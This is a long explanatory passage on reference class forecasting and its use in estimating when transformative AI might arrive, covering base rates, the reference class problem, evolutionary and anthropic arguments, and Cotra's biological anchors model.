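# Reference classes and the probability of transformative AI: why "it could happen" and "it is likely" need different evidence

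## What is a reference class, and what are we asking when we ask how likely transformative AI is?

Reference class forecasting is a way to estimate how likely an event is, or how a project will turn out, from the record of similar past cases. The forecaster picks a set of cases that resemble the one at hand, called the reference class (or sometimes the comparison class), and calculates how often the event occurred among them, which is the base rate. If 6 of the last 40 flights of a certain rocket failed, the base rate of failure is 15%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next flight would start from that figure.

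Forecasters have also applied the method to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They have no earlier transformative AIs to count, so they count other things, such as past inventions or economic upheavals, and their answers vary widely with the cases they choose.

### One event in several classes

A forecast from 2015 shows how much that choice can matter. Greece's newly elected government was in a standoff with the country's creditors, and banks were estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro. The German bank Commerzbank put it at 50% in mid-February, up from 25% a week before, according to Proto Thema's *Commerzbank puts the chances of a Grexit at 50%* (2015). Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and Dan Gardner mentioned the standoff in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) as an event that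 looks unique but has comparison classes. It has several, so a forecaster has to choose among them.

A Greek exit from the euro would have been a withdrawal from a treaty arrangement. Nineteen countries used the euro at the time, with about 220 country-years of membership, and none had left, which suggests a chance of a few percent at most. An exit would also have been a forced conversion of people's savings into a new currency. In 1990 Europe had three multinational federations with a common currency (the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia), and by 1995 all three had broken up into separate currencies. A forecaster who grouped Greece with them would start well above 50%. Another forecaster might treat it as a negotiation between a debtor and its lenders, and ask how often such talks fail.

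None of these classes fits well. The federations lost their currencies because the states fell apart, and the euro was only sixteen years old. The talks did break down for a time, and Greece missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund in June 2015. By August it had a new loan programme, and it kept the euro. A public forecasting question on Good Judgment Open, *Before 1 January 2017, will it be officially announced that Greece is leaving the eurozone?* (2015), closed as "no". That outcome does not settle which class was right, since Greece could well have stayed even if the chance of its leaving was 50%.

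The starting figure matters because it still affects the forecast after new evidence arrives. A probability held before a given piece of evidence is called a prior. Under Bayes' rule, we revise it by multiplying the prior odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose, for illustration, that a breakdown in talks is ten times as likely when Greece is on its way out as when it is not. A forecaster with a prior of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, which become 20 to 98, or about 17%. On the same evidence, a forecaster with a prior of 50% ends up at about 91%.

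Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, and forecasting from the particular workings of the case at hand is called the inside view. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a question from a 2019 tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One took the inside view, writing that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view, noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The date of the last launch gives a rough rate, while the remark about Kim can't be turned into a forecast without a further guess about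 how ignored he felt that summer.

Commerzbank's jump from 25% to 50% almost certainly came from the inside view, since no record of past cases changes that much in a week. Most forecasts combine the inside and outside views, and some writers complain that "outside view" has become a loose label for several different methods.

### Where the method comes from

The method grew out of research on planning errors. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people underestimate the cost and duration of their own projects because they neglect what the two called distributional information, meaning how similar cases usually turn out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, in which people base predictions on plans and scenarios.

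Their best-known illustration comes from one of Kahneman's own projects. In 1976 he was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year, each member wrote down how many months the team still needed to complete a draft, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. When asked how this team compared with those, the expert thought it was slightly below average.

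Kahneman and Lovallo read this as an even chance of failure, a little worse than the 40% base rate, which fits the expert's low opinion of the team. The members ignored the figures, carried on, and finished about eight years later. This is a single anecdote, and its base rate came from one person's memory. It became famous because the expert knew all the relevant statistics and still wrote down a guess in the same range as everyone else's.

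The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for construction projects, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out in three steps. The planner picks a class of past projects broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project in that distribution. In Flyvbjerg's database, the average cost overrun is 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. From these averages alone, the estimated cost of a railway bridge with a budget of £100 million would be about £145 million if it is classed as a rail project and about £134 million if it is classed as a bridge.

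The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2003–04. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5% among 39 transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. An earlier review of 50 large public projects had found an average of 38%. The two samples do not match well, because the earlier review covered all kinds of public procurement and Park could include only completed projects.

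A comparison with the United States, where planners had not adopted the method, partly makes up for this. There, 53% of 68 large transport projects stayed within budgets meant to hold 70% of the time, while in Britain 62% stayed within budgets meant to hold half the time. Park's evidence makes it likely that the method helped. The method corrected the average, but individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

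The method spread from construction to forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers won a contest that IARPA ran on geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2015. The project gave some of them an hour of training and asked them to note which parts of it they had used for each forecast. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), a review by AI Impacts, reports that forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average error score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.26 for the next-best tag. The forecasters chose the tags themselves, though, and they may have used comparison classes more often on easy questions. To avoid relying on self-reports, Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes in the forecasters' written reasons, and found that the top forecasters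 used them more.

Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting cautiously for the details of the case. The evidence for this advice comes from questions that resolved within a few years at most, as AI Impacts points out when considering what it means for AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that forecasts from precedent may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Building projects mostly avoid both problems, because even a city building its first tram line is using technology that other cities know well.

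### The reference class problem

Philosophers noticed this difficulty long before planners did. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. For example, if a fifty-year-old smokes and runs marathons, the death rate among fifty-year-old smokers differs from the rate among fifty-year-old marathon runners, and neither is obviously this person's chance of dying within ten years.

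Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out some bad choices, but it doesn't settle whether to use smokers or marathon runners when too few people are both. If we keep narrowing the class, it shrinks to a single person, for whom the death rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

The usual response was to treat this as a defect of frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the rival accounts have the same problem in other forms. On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, which depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical account, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence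 chosen and the language used to state it. On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, which depends on which features one counts as part of the set-up.

The remaining account, subjectivism, takes probabilities to be degrees of belief. Its most permissive form avoids the reference class problem because it requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But a consistent person may then believe almost anything about Greece, and it becomes unclear why anybody should act on that person's probability. If we also require beliefs to match known frequencies, we again have to decide which frequencies to use.

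Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional. A person can have one probability of death given that they smoke and another given that they run marathons, and the two do not conflict, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one. Hájek grants that the practical puzzle remains, since someone deciding whether to buy life insurance still has to choose which condition to use.

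The choice of account matters more for one-off events, such as Greece in 2015 or the next twenty years of AI research. The frequency of a single event is either 0 or 1, so 30% cannot be its frequency. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people have doubted whether unique events can have probabilities, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that it depends on how one defines the class. Forecasters generally read the 30% as a degree of belief, or credence, meaning that the forecaster would consider it fair to stake $30 to win $70. This reading also lets us test a forecaster's numbers across many events, because about three in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 30% should happen.

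Switching to credences does not remove the need to choose a reference class. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that it leaves open which objective facts should constrain those credences. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for a single one. With the British transport budgets, for example, the treasury could gain from a better average while being badly wrong about particular roads. Someone forecasting transformative AI has only one case, so a better average does not help.

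### Transformative AI and AGI

Which past events count as similar to transformative AI depends on how we describe it, so we need to define it before choosing a reference class. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and some estimates add that it must cost no more than a human does. AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. AGI that cost ten times a worker's wage might change the economy only slowly, and AI that was still poor at many human tasks might transform it anyway by speeding up research.

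For a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, history has perhaps two similar cases, the industrial revolution itself and the spread of farming. AGI looks more like a technical goal that researchers set themselves. They have set many such goals and met some, such as powered flight and a machine that beats the world chess champion, but have pursued others, such as commercial electricity from fusion, for decades without success. With the condition about cost, the natural comparison is to inventions that worked and then had to cover their costs. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and stopped in large part because it could not earn enough. A forecaster who puts the probability of AGI by some date at 60% and another who puts transformative AI by the same date at 30% may therefore not disagree.

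### Three questions

Even with a definition fixed, "could we get transformative AI?" can mean three things:

- The possibility question is whether the event can happen at all: can any machine do the intellectual work that human brains do?
- The sufficiency question is whether a stated input would bring the event about if someone supplied it: would a training run of 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, with present algorithms, be enough to produce AGI?
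- The probability question is how likely the event is by a stated date: what is the chance that transformative AI exists by the end of 2035?

Only the third question includes a date, and a base rate is one way to answer it. People often answer the first question as though that answered the third. A yes to the sufficiency question comes closer, but someone still has to estimate when, or whether, anyone will supply the computation. Even if the answer is no, better algorithms might reduce the computation needed.

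## Why does showing that superhuman AI is possible not show that it is likely?

The possibility question has the firmest answer of the three. Human brains show that physical objects can do general intellectual work. A forecast also needs premises about effort, cost and time, and the existence of brains provides little evidence about them.

### The argument from the brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it. He reasons that the human brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to physical laws, and that before long we will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be human-level AI.

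Each step has opponents. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that such a brain would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers could build a device that used the same processes. The philosopher John Searle argued that an emulation might have no mind at all. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that gave superintelligent answers would change the world whether or not it understood them. An opponent would then have to claim that something non-physical does part of the brain's work, which few scientists accept.

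Human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest level possible. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its signals travel more slowly than sound. Engineers face none of these limits. No superhuman brain exists as proof, so this step is less secure, but it would be a strange coincidence if natural selection had already reached the highest intelligence that physics allows.

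The argument is strong, but it gives no useful date. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that could stop superhuman AI from being built. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades, by about 2040. Those estimates rest on a separate judgement that software was the bottleneck and that nobody in 2010 had come close to the right algorithms. A reader who disagreed about the algorithms could have accepted every step of the argument and given a much earlier date.

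### What a date requires

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) put a date on human-level AI in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He argued that intelligence could not be impossibly hard to design because it had evolved more than once, citing octopuses that unscrewed jars to reach food, and clever crows, elephants and whales. Animal brains showed that AI was possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it. He estimated that computers were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, but that ten years of development could close the gap and human equivalence would follow "perhaps by the next decade". Human-level AI did not arrive in the 1980s, or for long afterwards.

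*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file in the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The critic also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Moravec and the critic agreed that human-level AI was possible, but disagreed about whether hardware or ideas were missing.

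To get from "possible" to a probability by a date, a forecaster has to add that people will try, that they can find a route with the effort available, that the result will be affordable, and that nothing will stop the work in time. Technologies have failed at each of these points:

- Hero of Alexandria described a ball that steam could spin in the first century, and as far as we know nobody tried to get useful work out of one.
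- Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers the Sun. Experimental reactors passed the temperature of the Sun's core in the 1970s, but no power station sells fusion electricity yet.
- Particle accelerators can turn bismuth into gold, at a cost far above the price of gold.
- The United States and the Soviet Union both used nuclear explosions for digging and for freeing natural gas, and both gave it up, partly because of the radioactivity.

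Flight is an encouraging comparison because it met all four conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers a forecaster who expected aeroplanes once engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. It also raises the objection that birds took billions of generations to evolve and people might need a process just as slow. The essay's data on engines show that the forecaster would have been right. But flight is only one case, and we remember it because it worked. Someone who expected fusion power as soon as reactors were hotter than the Sun would have been wrong, since reactors reached that point about fifty years ago and there is still no fusion power.

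Proving that AGI is possible can add little to the probability that it will be built, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a forecaster gives 98% to AGI being possible, 95% to people still trying hard to build it in twenty years, 50% to their having found a way by then, 80% to the result being affordable and 90% to nothing having stopped it. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives the overall probability, about 33.5%. Proof that AGI is possible would raise this to 34.2%, while lowering the chance of finding a way from 50% to 20% would cut it to 13.4%.

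### What we can learn from having evolved

Evolution seems to supply some of the missing evidence, because it produced human intelligence without foresight. Perhaps the problem is therefore not very hard and engineers will solve it soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined this argument and a variant in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. The variant also needs an estimate of evolution's computation, which was far beyond the capacity of any computer of the time.

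The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may not support that assumption. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it takes so much luck that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. On either hypothesis, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, just as a survey of lottery winners would find that all of them had won, whatever the odds. Because this observation is certain under both hypotheses, it does not change their relative odds. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

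Whether the effect cancels all of the evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

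Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, here the set of observers you count yourself among. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You are certain to get a low number after heads but have only a 1% chance of one after tails, so seeing a low number makes the odds 100 to 1 for heads.

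Under the other rule, the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so you start at 100 to 1 for tails. The low room number then cancels this exactly, and you end at even odds.

Under the self-sampling rule, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under the self-indication rule, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that a believer in this rule could face contrary evidence of a trillion trillion to one and still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. The same rule makes it certain that the universe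 contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we start by giving that any probability above zero. Many people find this too much to conclude from the fact that they exist. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, so it would be unwise to let a forecast about AI depend on either.

### Clever animals and hard steps

This problem affects other evidence less. We would be here whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness can be evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom argue that learning, memory and tool use have since evolved separately in several lineages, and that this rules out some of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Our credence that it was hard is divided among those ways,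 so ruling some out should lower it.

The case that birds evolved intelligence independently of mammals has since become stronger. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies that tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits looked much alike, but they formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions of the embryo's brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them independently. The independence was only partial, because the two groups share some of the DNA that controls this development. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions the popular idea that general intelligence is a computing capacity that evolved repeatedly in different lineages.

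Even if we accept the convergence, it is limited evidence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once and might have needed great luck. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, which could mean that the final steps are hard, or that the first species to get there drives out its rivals, as humans may have done with their closest relatives.

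Another clue is that humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable life. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for only another billion years or so. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that human evolution had to pass a few "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable life. On the rare planets where all the steps happen, they tend to be spread evenly over the time available, so the last of *n* steps comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through. Humans arrived about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps.

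Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson in which someone has to pick several locks by trial and error within an hour, and we hear only about the successes. In those cases, a lock that would normally take a million years opens about as quickly as one that would normally take ten hours. We can therefore estimate from the timing how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was.

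Researchers still disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none, and that humans came late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but adds about 1.5 billion years of such delays, which lowers the best fit from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson thinks the most likely hard steps are photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the origin of complex cells, and the traits that separate humans from other animals.

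Only the last of these matters much for AI, because engineers have electricity and do not need to recreate photosynthesis or the cell, however unlikely those were to evolve. Watson counts the human traits as a hard step because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years, and only one did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That one step could still be too hard for engineers, since its timing cannot show how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-sampling rule gives the evolutionary argument "perhaps moderate support", which seems about right for what was known in 2012. Since then, the abilities of AI systems have become much better evidence than those of animals such as crows.

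### Which technologies belong in the denominator

Another approach is to leave biology aside and ask how often possible technologies get built. The answer depends on which technologies we count. In a hypothetical survey of 100 technologies shown to be possible, people seriously pursue 40, and 15 of those exist within 30 years. The success rate is 15% among all the possible technologies and 37.5% among those pursued.

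If all we know about a technology is that it is possible, 15% is the right starting point. For AI, which has had large research programmes for decades, 37.5% fits better, because the 15% figure includes 60 technologies that nobody tried to build. It would be a mistake to use 37.5% for something nobody is working on, or to count only the 15 successes, as we do when flight is the only example we think of.

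A real list of this kind would be hard to compile, since few people keep records of things that nobody tried. The nearest substitute is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged that fewer than half had happened. The figure was about 80% in computers and communication, and about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

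Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes a fairly crude method in which eight judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Forecasts that averaged 2 or better counted as accurate, and about 45% passed. The judges differed widely, partly because some forecasts were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The futurist Andy Hines rescored the list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close, so the overall figure does not seem to depend much on who does the scoring.

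Two professional futurists, Kahn and Wiener, had picked these 100 items as very likely, not merely possible. They also listed "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean a chance of between 17% and 83% for each, which would put everything on the main list above 83%. About 45% of the main list proved correct, so they were badly overconfident. The success rate for everything that looked possible in 1967 was presumably lower still.

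Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concerned human hibernation, for short and for long periods. Ground squirrels hibernate, and so does at least one primate, the fat-tailed dwarf lemur of Madagascar. These animals show that something close to human hibernation is possible, but no human had hibernated by 2000.

The 80% success rate for computing forecasts supports a starting figure somewhat above 45% for a computing technology that people are seriously pursuing, but I would not apply the 80% itself to AGI. Albright explains that rate by trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967, and AI has benefited from the same kind of trend. But "pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated forecasts, needed only more and cheaper versions of a machine that businesses already owned, whereas AGI needs someone to find out how to do something new. The successes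 were also not independent. Cheap electronics made many of them come true together, so the 80% is closer to one correct forecast counted several times than to a long run of separate ones.

### Expecting it and ignoring it

Moravec's date is an example of the mistake of expecting something because it is possible. It is also a mistake to ignore something because nobody has proved it will happen. In 1967, when no satellite had broadcast directly to people's homes, Kahn and Wiener's list included a forecast that satellites would. A reader who ignored everything unproven would have dismissed that forecast along with human hibernation, but Albright's panel rated the satellite forecast among the four best.

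It is reasonable to ask for proof that something is possible, because a single example settles the question. Nobody can prove in advance that a future event will happen, so insisting on proof amounts to giving the event a probability of zero until it occurs. Someone who treats "unproven" as meaning about 1% is also making a forecast, and should be able to name a class of seriously pursued technologies that succeed that rarely. Even the 15% in the invented survey is close to the chance of rolling a six, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. Chalmers similarly argues that if there is even a small chance of superintelligence, we would do well to think about what form it might take.

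A bad argument for a high probability is not a reason to adopt a low probability. McCarthy's file is a good model because he doubted Moravec's reasoning about hardware but did not conclude that human-level AI was impossible, or even that it needed better computers.

### When a possibility argument raises a probability

An argument that AGI is possible should raise a reader's forecast if it makes them less confident that AGI is impossible. The chance of AGI by some date is the chance that it is possible, multiplied by the chance that it arrives by then if it is possible. Suppose the second figure is 30%. A reader of Penrose who gives only a 10% chance that AGI is possible has a forecast of 3%. If Chalmers's argument raises that 10% to 95%, the forecast rises to 28.5%, nearly ten times as high. A reader who started at 95% can never get above 30% by becoming more convinced that AGI is possible,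 and hearing the argument again in more vivid detail should not change their forecast.

This assumes that the 30% stays fixed, but it may not. Chalmers's argument relies on simulating physical processes as closely as necessary, which might take more computation than anyone will ever have. If the argument persuades someone to move 20 percentage points from "impossible" to "possible, but only with an absurd amount of computation", their forecast for 2050 should not change.

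Evidence about how hard AGI is to find can change a forecast more than evidence that it is possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that AGI is too hard to find by 2050, and a 40% probability that it is easier, with a 50% chance of being found by then. The forecast is 20%. If the separate evolution of intelligence in some birds and octopuses persuades the forecaster to lower the 60% to 40%, the forecast becomes 30%. Under the self-sampling rule, the fact that humans evolved could not by itself justify that change, because we would have observed it either way.

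## How does a claim about sufficient computing power become a probability?

Nobody can measure how close researchers are to finding a way to build AGI, so some forecasters look instead at the computation used to train AI models, which they can measure. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, while it works through a very large number of examples. These forecasters estimate how much computation would be enough to train a transformative model, and then when somebody will be able to afford it. Unlike the argument from the brain, this method produces a date, but only for when enough computation becomes affordable. Estimating the probability of transformative AI from that date takes further steps.

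### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020) made the best-known forecast of this type, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, while an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a project could afford that much. A transformative model is a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies of it were run.

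Since nobody had trained such a model, Cotra looked for biological quantities, called anchors, that might indicate how much computation training would require. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is about 10²⁴ operations over 32 years. Cotra adjusted this to about 10²⁸, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

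The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, with an average nervous system like that of a nematode worm. Together they would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over roughly a billion years. Training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations, which these creatures would perform in about a thirtieth of a second.

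Three more anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model. They take the training computation to be the product of three quantities:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the number of operations the model uses to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶, ten times the estimate for the brain. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. *N* is the number of such experiences training requires. It grows with the number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. If a model needed one 30-second experience per parameter, training would take 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² operations.

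The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer-service calls might learn from feedback on a few seconds of speech, but one that has to learn new skills as people do might need experiences lasting months, because it takes that long to see whether the learning worked. Cotra therefore used short, medium and long horizons. The remaining genome anchor combines a long horizon with far fewer parameters, one for each byte of the human genome.

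The table gives Cotra's weights, together with the median requirements listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that summarised the report in 2022.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, experiences of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
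| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, experiences of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, experiences of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

If we add up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the fewest operations, we reach 50% in the middle of the medium-horizon row, so the median requirement is roughly 10³⁵ operations.

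The weights are judgements about whether a given amount of computation would be sufficient. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's. Cotra thought other values were defensible, including 75% for the evolution anchor and about a third for the long-horizon anchor.

Cotra also took into account that transformative AI did not exist yet. If 10²³ operations were enough, a company would probably have noticed, since AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train. Cotra therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ and lowered the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

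### From a requirement to a date

To find out when these amounts would become affordable, Cotra made three assumptions about growth, which Epoch AI summarises:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

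Computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress together determine the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. After 2025, they multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, until prices and spending reach their limits.

The probability for a given year is then the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the largest training run anyone could afford by that year. Once a project could afford 10³⁵ operations, measured in 2020 terms, that share would be about half. The resulting probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The bottom row of the table limits the 2100 figure, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor's computation was not enough.

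### From available computation to arrival

The 47% is the chance that enough computation will be available by 2050. Cotra's report warns that this is not directly the chance of transformative AI, as Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, pointed out. (Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy at the time.) The two are related as follows:

P(arrival by year *Y*) ≥ P(enough computation is available by *Y*) × P(someone uses it and it works by *Y*, given that it is available)

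The last factor is less than 1 because a project needs more than computation. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, mentions hiring researchers and giving a model enormous numbers of tries at a task such as scientific research, which may be prohibitively difficult. A company may also decide not to spend the money, or regulators may delay the project.

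The right-hand side is a lower bound because it covers only one route. Researchers might first find an algorithm that needs much less computing power, perhaps by drawing on neuroscience, or combine many narrower systems, and never carry out the huge training run.

Suppose a forecaster accepts the 47% and gives an 80% chance that somebody uses the computation successfully by 2050. The lower bound is then 37.6%. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival by some other route in the remaining 62.4% of cases, the total is about 43.8%. The two corrections nearly cancel here, but they may not for other dates. Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, because a few years would be too little time to prepare data and test a system, and to underestimate it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found a different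 path by then. After informally weighing the considerations on each side, Cotra treated the output as a rough central estimate.

Karnofsky used the report to judge which probabilities were defensible. The largest training runs in the report's plausible range would be affordable by about 2060, so he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He would usually translate mild surprise into 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. He also gave a probability of at least 10% by 2036 and about two thirds by 2100. These figures depend on the computation estimates and on considerable judgement about everything else.

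Forecasters can differ widely over factors other than computing power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters predicted future computing prices, spending on training and improvements in algorithms. Hadshar, working with the institute, put these predictions into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance that enough computation would be available by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that economic growth would exceed 15% a year by 2100 was 2.75%. Transformative AI might not raise economic growth that far, and the superforecasters had not endorsed Cotra's distribution for how much computation transformative AI would require. Still, 60% and 2.75% are so far apart that most of the disagreement must lie outside the assumptions about growth in available computation.

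### Would a trillion times more computation be enough?

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, turned the central disagreement into a single question. Suppose that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude) faster, so that projects that actually used 10²³ operations could have used 10³⁵. What is the chance that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020, with only the ideas people had at the time?

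To help readers answer, Kokotajlo sketched five projects:

- A game-playing model the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and the text of the internet.
- A text predictor with 10¹⁷ parameters, with many copies that divide up tasks and check one another's work.
- A simulated world in which intelligence evolves again.
- Automated engineering, in which a program tests huge numbers of designs in very detailed simulations.
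- A rough simulation of a scanned human brain, adjusted repeatedly until it learns.

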